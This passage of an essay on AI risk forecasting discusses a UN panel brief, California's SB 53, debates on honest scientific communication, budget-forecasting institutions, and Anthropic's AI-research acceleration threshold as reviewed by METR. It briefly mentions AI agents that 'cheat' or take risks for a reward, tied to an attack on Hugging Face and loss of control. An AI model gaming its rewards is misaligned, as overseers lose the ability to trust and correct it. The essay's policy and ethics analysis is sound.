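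Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make a similar complaint about the September brief. They ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief, and why it treated the attack mainly as a problem with AI agents when they see it as a familiar failure of security and oversight by a company. The panel says that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour that results from corporate choices. But Tucker and colleagues find that it does not keep to this elsewhere, for example when it writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit the group. In a milder example, the press release gives the immediate lesson as "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", without saying who overlooked them.

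Tucker and colleagues would rather make companies pay for the damage their systems cause. This has a real advantage, because officials could agree on liability even if they disagree about extinction and other catastrophic risks. But the panel's brief gives a good reason why liability may not be enough: some losses would be too large for a single firm to cover. A company worth $100 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage has little reason to worry about the last $900 billion.

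### California's report and SB 53

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes from the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, he wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", but that he wanted a solution based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He then convened a working group to provide one. According to the California State Senate, the group's leaders were the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley.

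*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on June 17, sets out principles for legislation without endorsing any particular bill. The principles include whistleblower protections and other transparency measures, according to MLex's *California working group releases report on frontier AI policy* (2025). The working group also favoured outside evaluation of AI models and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

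Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, describes the bill as an attempt "to implement the report's recommendations" and as much narrower than SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both bills, also cited the report in his statement to the California Legislature. These statements point to instrumental use, but comparing the bill's provisions with the report is a better test than relying on a politician's word.

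| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in February 2025 | Working group, June 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | In favour | Yes |
| Published safety plans | Yes | No | In favour | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | No | In favour | Yes |
| Outside checks on developers | Annual audits | No | In favour | Developers only have to disclose any they use |
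| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No recommendation | No |

The whistleblower protections can't have come from the final report, because they were already in SB 53 in February. The Senate's 37–0 vote for the bill, recorded in the committee's analysis, also came before the report was finished. Wiener added the provisions on safety plans and incident reports in July, a few weeks after the report appeared, which suggests that it influenced them.

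But SB 1047 had contained similar provisions, so Wiener already knew about them. The report probably mattered mainly because Newsom had asked for it. Wiener needed Newsom's signature, and Newsom would have found it awkward to veto measures that his own experts supported. The report therefore showed Wiener which parts of the old bill he could bring back.

The legislature would very likely have acted anyway. It had passed a stricter bill the year before, and Newsom had promised in his veto message that California would not abandon its responsibility. But without the report, the result might have been another veto or a quite different law. The working group probably affected which AI law California got and how soon, but not whether the state wanted one. Correspondence between the two men's offices could confirm or refute this.

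Lawmakers didn't follow the report where following it would have cost companies the most. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The remaining requirements were close to what leading companies already did. Wiener's office said the bill turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law, and the International AI Safety Report counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Similarly, the American cities that tested new letters adopted changes mainly where a routine already existed.

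Newsom and Wiener also used the experts symbolically. By appointing distinguished experts after an unpopular veto, Newsom could show that he took the danger seriously, and Wiener could then quote them in support of a bill he already wanted. The report's practical influence was still real, and this symbolic use may even explain it.

The working group achieved this much without stating a probability, let alone exaggerating one. Safety plans and incident reports impose a small enough burden that a legislator who thought the risk was 1% and one who thought it was 10% could both vote for them. The same approach would be less helpful for a more burdensome measure, such as halting the training of new models, where a legislator's vote might depend on whether they thought the risk was 1% or 10%.

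### How much evidence should a government need?

Rishi Bommasani, the California report's first author, co-wrote a 2025 article in *Science* with colleagues including all three of the working group's leaders. It argued that AI policy should rest on evidence and also generate more of it. It said governments could require companies to disclose their safety practices, encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

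*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had warned about the phrase earlier that year. The paper agrees that evidence is indispensable, but argues that a government which demands too much of it before acting will systematically neglect some dangers. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and decide what to release. Harms that are easy to measure get studied first, and harms without precedent have no record to study. The paper also notes that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation.

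The two groups agree on more than this suggests. Casper's group concluded that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people find, study and debate the risks, and listed 15 ways for governments to do it, many of which resemble what Bommasani's group wants. SB 53's incident reports would satisfy both groups. They disagree on what governments should do about the more expensive measures while the evidence is still coming in.

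An example shows what that depends on. Suppose a new kind of AI has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, it will cause a loss of 100 unless the government passes a strict law, which costs 10. A dangerous AI has a 10% chance of causing that loss within the next year. A reporting law, which costs 1, would reveal by the end of the year whether the AI is dangerous.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
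| Pass the strict law now | 10 |
| Wait a year without learning anything, then pass it | 11.8 |
| Pass the reporting law now, and the strict law in a year if the AI is dangerous | 4.8 |

Here, waiting is better than acting at once, but only if the government uses the time to gather evidence. Otherwise, waiting is worse. Bommasani's group is right that policy can produce the evidence that later decisions need. Casper's group is also right that a call for more evidence is worthless from someone who won't help collect it.

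If the disaster would cost 10,000 instead of 100, the strict law becomes the better choice, because passing the reporting law and waiting has an expected cost of about 203, while the strict law still costs 10. The case for waiting also weakens if the harm is likely to come sooner or if the reports would provide less conclusive evidence. To choose between acting and waiting, an official facing the evidence dilemma therefore needs a forecast of how large the loss could be and how likely it is to arrive before the evidence does.

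A demand for more evidence can be a form of symbolic use. Weiss's tactical model includes officials who point to research in progress to deflect pressure, and companies can do the same. One way to recognise this is to check whether the people asking for more evidence support the rules that would produce it. If a company opposed SB 1047 for lack of evidence and then opposed incident reporting, that would be a reason to suspect symbolic use, though the company might honestly think the particular reporting rule was badly designed. People who want quick action can also use evidence symbolically, as Guterres did when he presented the panel's report as a reason not to wait.

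### Does it help to recommend nothing?

Advisers who don't recommend a policy should find it easier to be accurate, because they have less reason to slant their findings. Officials also have less reason to suspect them of doing so. But an advisory body can give probabilities without recommending a policy, as weather forecasters do. When the UN panel wrote about losing control of AI, it declined to give probabilities or recommend a policy. It avoided error there largely by making no claim that events could contradict.

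Formal neutrality also does not hide what the members want. Bengio often warns in public that AI could cause a catastrophe, and an official who distrusts those warnings will probably distrust a brief from a panel he co-chairs, even if it contains no recommendations. Requiring 40 people from every region of the world to broadly agree on the text protects the panel's credibility better than formal neutrality does.

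It's unclear how much influence the international bodies lose by recommending nothing. California's working group has the most visible effect on policy of the three, but a governor had asked for its advice, a single legislature was ready to act, and a bill was already under way. The UN panel advises more than 190 governments, many of which have little capacity to regulate AI. Recommendations would probably help officials who want to know what to do, like the White House adviser who found no usable course of action in the Yugoslavia estimate. They would also give governments that dislike the recommendations a reason to reject the science. Listing options from other industries, as the panel did in September, gives officials possible courses of action at less political risk.

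There is much better evidence that persuasion now works through the choice of topics and words. In July the panel listed subjects for future briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules. It then devoted the first brief to loss of control. The Hugging Face attack was a good reason to change plans, but the choice drew world leaders' attention to that danger however carefully the panel worded its conclusions. If Tucker and colleagues had written the brief, they might have used the same incident to focus on corporate liability. The two versions would have pointed officials towards different laws, without either needing a false statement or a recommendation.

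Influence through the choice of topic is harder to challenge than open advice. California's working group said publicly that it favoured outside evaluation, so companies could argue against audits and legislators could remove audits from the bill. But governments at the UN never got to debate whether the panel's first brief should be about loss of control.

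## Is it ever right to shape a forecast for effect?

The UN panel influenced governments through its choice of topic, without misstating any finding. Philosophers of science have debated since the 1950s whether an adviser's values should also be allowed to affect what she says is true.

### How much evidence is enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that science requires value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison should want to be much surer than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of error in going beyond the evidence. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's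 physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

Heather Douglas revived the argument half a century later in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. One of her examples, retold in Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013), concerns dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. If toxicologists wrongly decide that dioxins are highly carcinogenic, governments will shut down useful businesses, and if they wrongly decide the opposite, the public will keep breathing and eating something harmful. Douglas thinks scientists, like everyone else, have a duty to consider whom their mistakes could hurt. Betz finds this stronger than Rudner's version, because a scientist could escape Rudner's conclusion by rolling a die whenever the evidence ran out. That might keep her values out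 of the result, but it would be irresponsible when a mistake could hurt people.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Suppose tests on a sample make it very likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. Whether that probability is high enough depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, which the scientist can't learn from the hypothesis. Since no single verdict suits both uses, the scientist should report the probability so that each user can judge whether it is high enough. One honest forecast can likewise serve many officials with different decision thresholds.

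Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, so she must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Douglas adds that a scientist who describes her uncertainty must still judge whether the description is accurate enough, which depends on how bad an error would be. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, supports Rudner's conclusion by considering the form in which advisers must report. For example, a scientist who puts a probability between 60% and 70% must choose between "likely" and "about as likely as not" on the climate panel's scale, and in choosing she may reasonably consider which mistake would do more harm.

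Betz thinks scientists can avoid all such choices by weakening what they say. They can give a range, say only that something is possible, make a claim conditional on an assumption they don't endorse, or, in the extreme case, admit that they don't know. If they hedge enough, their statements become as certain as the fact that coal burns, which nobody needs to consult their values to accept. His model is the climate panel's guidance, which lists six levels of knowledge and the kind of statement that suits each. Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, objects in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that the panel still has to "translate" its claims.

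Hedging makes an adviser less likely to be wrong, but it also gives officials less to act on, as with the UN panel's refusal to estimate the risk of extinction. Betz accepts that hedged advice might lead to worse decisions in some circumstances, though he says the critics who worry about this haven't given detailed evidence.

### What inductive risk permits

Rudner and Douglas seem right that values can affect some of a forecaster's choices, such as how long she keeps checking before she publishes, which errors she looks for hardest, and when she issues a warning. Suppose a needless warning does 1 unit of harm, while silence about a real danger does 19. She should warn whenever the probability of danger is above 5%. A colleague who thought the two mistakes equally bad would wait until it was above 50%. They could therefore agree that the probability is 6% and still disagree about whether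 to warn.

None of this justifies a forecaster saying 30% when she believes 6%. Inductive risk concerns how she settles on an estimate when the evidence leaves her a choice. Once she has settled on one, reporting a different figure misstates what she thinks.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose the evidence fits anything from 5% to 20% about equally well, and she picks 20% because an underestimate would be worse than an overestimate. She could defend that figure sincerely. But if an official already acts at low probabilities because he too thinks a disaster would be terrible, he will count the same worry twice. She can prevent this by giving the whole range or by telling him that 20% is deliberately cautious. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements in their work, so his argument doesn't justify hiding one.

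The Iraq estimate shows how shaping a forecast for effect can go wrong. After underestimating Iraq in 1990, analysts had an understandable reason to raise the alarm on less evidence the next time. But they claimed high confidence when they could have said that the evidence was thin and that underestimating Iraq again would be dangerous.

### Misleading people towards the truth

Stephen John gives a more radical defence of strategic communication in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018). He denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent.

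Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out John's reasoning before arguing against it. Non-scientists seldom judge the evidence for themselves. They accept a claim if they respect scientific standards and think scientific institutions let through only claims that meet them. Many climate sceptics respect the standards but think the institutions are corrupt. John believes the public judges these institutions by a false picture of how science works. For instance, people may think good scientists are never dogmatic, but a new theory often needs stubborn defenders until the evidence comes in. Seeing how scientists really work can then make these people distrust a sound result.

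His main example is the climate scientists' emails that became public just before an international summit in 2009. In one, a scientist had written of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Moore (2018) recounts in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* that the director of the research unit later admitted that the emails "do not read well". Eight separate investigations followed, and in Moore's view a closer look revealed nothing like fraud. Outsiders had read a private conversation with the wrong idea of how good scientists talk to each other.

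John makes a similar case about uncertainty. Officials may take an honest range as a sign of incompetence or as an excuse to delay. He thinks scientists should be honest by default but may sometimes give a falsely precise figure if it will lead people to believe something true. He calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. In his example, a shepherd sees one wolf but cries "a pack of wolves" because the villagers won't come out for one. The cry is false, but it leads them to believe, correctly, that the sheep are in danger.

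Experts already shape what they tell people for effect more than they admit. Moore quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says his colleagues argue about the effects of trade agreements in seminars but keep their doubts out of public debate to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians". In a 1961 survey, about 90% of the doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Those doctors thought they were being kind, but few people would defend them now.

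John (2018) does set a limit in *Scientific deceit*, where he condemns "wishful speaking", his term for a scientist asserting something that isn't well established by scientific standards because of the good that will follow if people believe it. He imagines an epidemiologist who doesn't have enough evidence that a vaccine is safe but says that it is, to keep vaccination rates up. John calls this deceit, even though in his example the vaccine would do more good than harm even if it were unsafe.

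Figdor doesn't see why the shepherd is any better than the epidemiologist. Both use other people's beliefs as a tool, and the shepherd wants his sheep saved at least as much as he wants the villagers to be well informed. Kelsall also rejects John's view as paternalistic in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*.

Moore's objections are more practical. Well-leading stops working as soon as the audience learns about it, so an expert can never admit to it. It also works only on people who already trust the expert, and the people in John's example didn't. Moore adds that most people don't judge experts on their own. They rely on journalists, campaigners or members of parliament who have spent more time on the subject and can tell an ordinary private email from evidence of fraud. An expert who hides her doubts from the public usually has to hide them from these people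 too, who are the most likely to find out.

A more important difficulty for AI is that John's model of learning from experts may fit settled findings better than open-ended research, as O'Rourke (2018) suggests in *To better enable others to avoid being misled when trying to learn*, a statistician's comment on John's paper. A climate scientist who leaves out a complication is protecting a result that many colleagues have checked, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such result. Their estimates of extinction risk range from well under 1% to about 50%, so someone who "well-leads" the public towards a high figure is leading it towards her own opinion.

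### Five principles, and a forecaster who believes 10%

Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer, in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, start from sea-level projections that left out faster ice flow. They worry that the incomplete figures led some readers to underestimate the danger, and they want scientists to make such choices on principle rather than case by case. They propose five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. Scientists may trade off the principles that are only means to an end against one another, but other principles matter in themselves, and honesty is the obvious candidate. An adviser can sensibly give up some precision to make her answer more relevant, but an answer she doesn't believe has no relevance to what the official needs to know.

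Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, but her audience treats anything below 50% as "unlikely" and ignores it. The table shows four things she could tell them, assuming a precaution would prevent the whole loss.

| What she says | What they will probably conclude | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "10%" and nothing else | It won't happen | A true statement leaves a false impression |
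| "60%" | It will probably happen | They may pay 40 to avoid an expected loss of 10 |
| "It could well happen" | Anything from a small chance to a large one | Nobody can check it or use it |
| "10%, so a precaution is worth buying if it costs less than a tenth of the loss" | It probably won't happen, but cheap protection makes sense | It takes longer, and they may still do nothing |

John's argument is strongest against giving "10%" without explanation. If the audience hears it as zero, the honest forecaster has knowingly left them with a false belief. Saying "60%" would at least persuade them that the danger deserves attention, much as the shepherd's cry does.

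But whether a risk "deserves attention" depends on what protection costs and how much risk people will accept, whereas a wolf near the sheep is a fact. The forecaster therefore has no scientific finding to lead people towards. Her "60%" also looks like wishful speaking by John's own definition, since the evidence doesn't establish it and she says it for its consequences.

The principles that Keohane and colleagues propose lead to something like the last row. The audience misunderstands what a 10% chance means for a decision, so she should correct that mistake without changing the probability. She can add her range, explain how she reached it and say who disagrees. People can learn to use probabilities, as they did in the road-salting experiment. An honest figure also protects the official who relies on it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* points out that decision-makers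 need to know how strong the science behind their decisions is, because otherwise opponents can attack weaknesses that the decision-makers didn't know about.

The principles can't guarantee that anyone will act. An official who hears the forecast and does nothing may not have understood it, in which case the forecaster can try again in other words. Or he may have understood it and be willing to accept a one-in-ten risk.

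### Advisers and advocates

In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles that experts such as forecasters can take. A pure scientist publishes her results and doesn't concern herself with how they are used. A science arbiter answers officials' factual questions, such as how much a testing law would reduce a risk. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy. An honest broker sets out a range of options and their likely effects, so that officials can choose according to their own values.

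Pielke thinks all four roles are legitimate. He objects to stealth advocacy, in which an expert claims to be reporting the science while trying to steer people towards the policy she prefers. A slanted forecast is an extreme case of this. The AI 2027 team was at least open about its advocacy when it published AI 2040 as a recommendation, and so was California's working group when it endorsed outside evaluation.

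The most useful role depends on what people disagree about. Pielke contrasts people who hear that a tornado is coming with a legislature debating abortion. The people facing the tornado share a goal, so good information is almost enough for them to decide what to do, but no amount of data will settle the abortion debate. AI risk has elements of both. Nobody wants a catastrophe, but people differ over how much economic growth or freedom they would give up to make one less likely. An arbiter can help with the shared goal, but the disagreement over trade-offs calls for a broker or an open advocate. Brokering is hard for one forecaster, who can't know every option and will tend to describe her favourite best.

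Paul Cairney and Kathryn Oliver, who study how governments use evidence, asked in a 2017 article how far researchers should go to persuade policymakers. They argued that evidence can reduce officials' uncertainty, but that it takes persuasion to settle how they see a problem, such as whether AI is mainly a matter of safety or of competition with China. They noted that effective campaigners combine evidence with manipulative emotional appeals, and asked whether scientists should do the same or whether the damage to their reputation would outweigh the gains. They recommended simple stories and long-term engagement, but left each researcher to decide how far to go.

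A forecaster can answer this a little more definitely, because she can compare her estimate with the impression she leaves. She can describe the attack on Hugging Face as vividly as she likes if the official comes away with roughly her estimate of how likely something worse is. If she tells the story to make him forget the estimate, she is manipulating him, even if every detail is true.

### Honesty among people who worry about AI

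People in AI safety have had this argument about their own statements, mostly about whether it is right to understate their views. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) reported hearing the same reasoning from too many of the researchers, investors and politicians they spoke to. These people would like progress towards human-level AI to stop but think that is infeasible, so they argue for milder measures. They keep quiet about their real views because sounding extreme would make them less credible. They avoid outright lies and call this being tactical. Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and Alfour still thought it was dishonest.

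Some readers objected that leaving something out isn't lying. A follow-up post, *On lies and liars*, cites one who pointed out that witnesses in court must swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth, which would be unnecessary if omissions were already lies. That is a fair point about the word "lie", but it doesn't show that omissions are harmless, since courts ask for the whole truth because a witness can deceive a jury by leaving things out.

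One participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published conversation, agreed that people who hide their full beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest. She used to make much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but after moving to Washington she had more sympathy for people who work with government, and she thought the talk of lying and cowardice was misplaced.

Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. He takes the opposite view of tact in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urging people to say what they believe "loudly and often", perhaps especially if they work in policy. He thinks listeners notice embarrassment, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief teaches them to dismiss it. One reader replied that confidence is useful, but that treating a belief as obvious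 is usually a mistake when the audience doesn't find it obvious. Another admitted they had sometimes been more cautious about sharing such views than now seemed right.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, since both allow an adviser to choose her words. They differ over what she may leave unsaid, and the test from the Red River flood helps here too. Suppose an adviser believes the risk of catastrophe is 30% and that a law on incident reporting would lower it to 28%. She can recommend the law without mentioning that she would rather halt AI development, because she doesn't owe an official a full account of her politics. But if he asks whether the law would deal with the danger and she says only that it would help a lot, he will form a belief that he would drop if he knew what she believed.

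Understating a risk to stay credible breaks the same rule as overstating it to create urgency. A forecaster who believes 30% and says 10% worsens her expected Brier score by 0.04, as much as one who believes 10% and says 30%. Understatement is easier to excuse because it looks like modesty, but it also affects how other forecasters are judged. If fifty experts privately believe 20% and each says 5% to sound reasonable, a fifty-first who says 20% will seem alarmist. Officials will also reasonably conclude that the experts agree on 5%.

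### Who is entitled to decide?

The case for slanting a forecast looks strongest when the stakes are enormous. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people, and that exaggerating this risk would make a precaution that prevents it one percentage point more likely. By her own figures, exaggerating would save eight million lives on average, which can make a rule against misstating a number seem fussy.

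But the same arithmetic applies to the harm from exaggerating. If officials discover the exaggeration and become one percentage point less likely to heed a later, equally serious warning, the expected loss is eight million lives. Other experts can also reason this way. One who believes that AI will soon cure major diseases could calculate that each year of delay kills millions, and report a 10% risk as 1%. An official would then hear 60% from one well-meaning expert and 1% from another, when both believe 10%.

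The other objection doesn't depend on what the numbers turn out to be. Betz argues that scientists should keep their values out of their findings because, in a democracy, elected institutions should choose society's goals, not "a handful of experts". Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 10% but tells an official it is 60% so that he will act. She has decided for him that 10% is too much risk. If she had told him 10%, he would have had to make that decision himself, and voters could have punished him if they disagreed. Voters can't remove the forecaster, and the official they can remove doesn't know that she made the decision for him.

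Her best answer is that elections leave out many of the people at risk, such as foreigners and future generations. This is a serious complaint about existing democracies, but it supports reporting the honest 10% and taking the argument to the press, the courts or the people the official has left out.

None of these objections would apply to an open policy of warning early. A forecaster can announce that she warns at 5% because a missed catastrophe would be much worse than a false alarm, and her warnings will still be useful to people who know this. But saying 60% when she believes 10% works only if her audience doesn't know she is doing it.

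That doesn't rule out every lie. John says only that deceit by scientists is normally wrong, and most people would forgive a forecaster who lied to stop an official from knowingly starting a disaster. But that official understands the danger and means to cause it, whereas the officials AI forecasters usually complain about are busy, sceptical or weighing other priorities, as they are entitled to be.

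## Which arrangements can deliver both accuracy and uptake?

An honest forecaster has less reason to exaggerate if officials already have to respond to her forecast. Governments, aid agencies and AI companies have tried several ways to arrange this. Each makes forecasts harder to ignore, but most also give someone a new reason to interfere with them.

### Officials set the questions

The arrangement that needs the fewest resources starts with an official telling forecasters what decision he faces. The forecasters turn it into questions with clear outcomes and estimate the risk with and without the policy he is considering, because he couldn't tell from a single probability whether the policy would help.

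The answers could look like those in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI and biological weapons. Its researchers wrote the questions themselves but chose ones that an official could use. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert thought AI as good as top virologists would raise the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. The median expert put the risk at about 0.4% if screening of DNA orders were compulsory and the models had strong protections against misuse.

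By these estimates, the safeguards would cut the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people by 1.1 percentage points, saving at least 1,100 lives a year on average. Officials can compare that with the cost of screening, so forecasters don't have to exaggerate the risk to persuade them.

Experts in a technical field often have little practice with probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to help them. The experts do calibration exercises, then give a best guess and a range for each quantity. Superforecasters question their reasons in a group discussion, and the experts can then revise their figures. To save the experts' time, the method skips quantities that AI could hardly change.

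This arrangement can fail if forecasters are asked about the wrong condition. AI matched the virologists in 2025, but only on a written test. That summer the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work related to making a virus, and access to AI did not significantly help them complete it. An official who treated the 1.5% as the current risk might therefore have relied on a condition that AI had met only on the written test.

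The trial was also a useful forecasting question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters predicted its results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. They also predicted that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the risk would be about twice as high. Such a result would give officials a better warning sign than the written test, but somebody would have to repeat the trial, because the AI systems in the first one are now well over a year old.

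Officials who control the questions can also avoid asking those with embarrassing answers. Letting opposition politicians choose some of them would help.

### A forecast the government must use or answer

Until 2010 the British Treasury made the economic forecasts that its own budgets depended on. The government then gave the job to a new independent body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The OBR publishes five-year forecasts twice a year. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, who runs the Treasury, normally adopts them as the official forecasts and must explain any disagreement to Parliament.

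In September 2022 Chancellor Kwasi Kwarteng announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Investors sold British government debt, the pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and he lost his job within weeks. The missing forecast was only one reason for the panic, but Parliament has since passed a law requiring the OBR to assess any package that large. An AI office would lack this kind of support, because nobody would punish a government within hours for ignoring a forecast of AI risk, as bond traders can when it ignores a budget forecast.

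The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) must also assess its own accuracy every year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares three forecasts of government borrowing in 2024–25 with the actual figure of £152 billion.

| Date of forecast | Borrowing forecast | How much higher spending was | How much higher revenue was |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 (scenario) | £116 billion | £216 billion | £180 billion |
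| March 2023 | £85 billion | £101 billion | £35 billion |
| March 2024 | £87 billion | £64 billion | About zero |

The oldest forecast came closest, but only because two very large errors nearly cancelled out. Nobody would have noticed this if the OBR had published only the totals. A forecast of AI risk could likewise be about right because the forecaster underestimated how fast AI would advance and overestimated how dangerous it would be once it arrived.

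The OBR also explains why it missed. Inflation and interest rates stayed higher than it expected, and in the autumn of 2024 a new government raised departmental spending. The OBR assumes in its forecasts that the government will do what it has said, so missing the spending increase wasn't a misjudgement about the economy. The OBR uses the word "error" only for mistakes it would have corrected before publication if it had spotted them.

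Two forecasts that were each about £65 billion too low are weak evidence that independent forecasts are generally too optimistic, because the same shocks affected both. International comparisons are more informative. In 2013 the economists Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger found that European governments' budget forecasts were too optimistic on average, but less so in eurozone countries where an independent institution provided the forecasts. Governments that set up such an institution may already have been more careful, so the institution may not explain all of the difference.

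A government can influence the OBR's forecasts through the policies it announces, even though it can't change the forecasts themselves. By law, the OBR has to base its forecasts on stated policy and can't consider alternatives. For more than a decade, chancellors announced future rises in fuel duty, which the OBR had to count as revenue, and then cancelled them. A government could do the same with an AI office by announcing a strict testing law, taking credit for the lower risk in the next forecast and never bringing the law into force. The office would need the freedom to publish a second estimate that assumes the law never takes effect.

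Ministers can also use an independent office to avoid responsibility. In March 2026 a parliamentarian asked for the government's own assessment of how accurate the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)'s forecasts were. Livermore, a Treasury minister, replied in a written answer (*Office for Budget Responsibility*, 2026) that forecasts were the OBR's responsibility and pointed to its yearly review.

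### Agreeing on the trigger beforehand

An official who must respond to a forecast can still take months to do so. Some aid agencies avoid this delay by deciding in advance which forecasts will trigger a payment, how large it will be, and what it will fund.

In July 2020 a flood model showed a high probability of severe flooding on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh within about ten days. Under a plan agreed beforehand, this was the signal for UN agencies to get ready. A few days later the national flood centre's shorter-range forecast met a second trigger, and the agencies began handing out money and supplies before the water peaked. The UN's emergency fund had committed about $5 million, and more than 20,000 families received about $53 each.

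Ashley Pople and colleagues later compared families who got the money with similar families the agencies hadn't reached in time. Those who got it were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. The agencies hadn't chosen families at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but this is some of the best evidence that acting on a forecast works better than waiting for the disaster. The planners had also accepted in advance that they would sometimes pay for a flood that never came, so the forecasters didn't have to sound certain.

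A trigger fails when the model behind it is inaccurate. Malawi had bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that based payouts on a computer model of rainfall and crops. In 2016 more than six million Malawians needed food aid, but the model's estimate of the number affected was so low that the insurance paid nothing. The estimate was based on the assumption that farmers were growing a slow-ripening maize, when many had switched to a faster kind that needed rain at different times. The insurer corrected the model and agreed that November to pay about $8 million, months after the government had declared an emergency.

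### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

AI companies also set triggers in their own safety policies. One of Anthropic's triggers covers AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets this trigger if it observes or expects its AI to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

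In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in a private version of the same document. There it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

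The evaluation group METR saw the private version. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

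METR had already found fault with Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the risk.

METR published a fuller investigation alongside its November review. From mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, data on how the company trains its models, and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports the uncertainty around this figure:

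| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of test scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same scores, other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, which it described as a subjective estimate.

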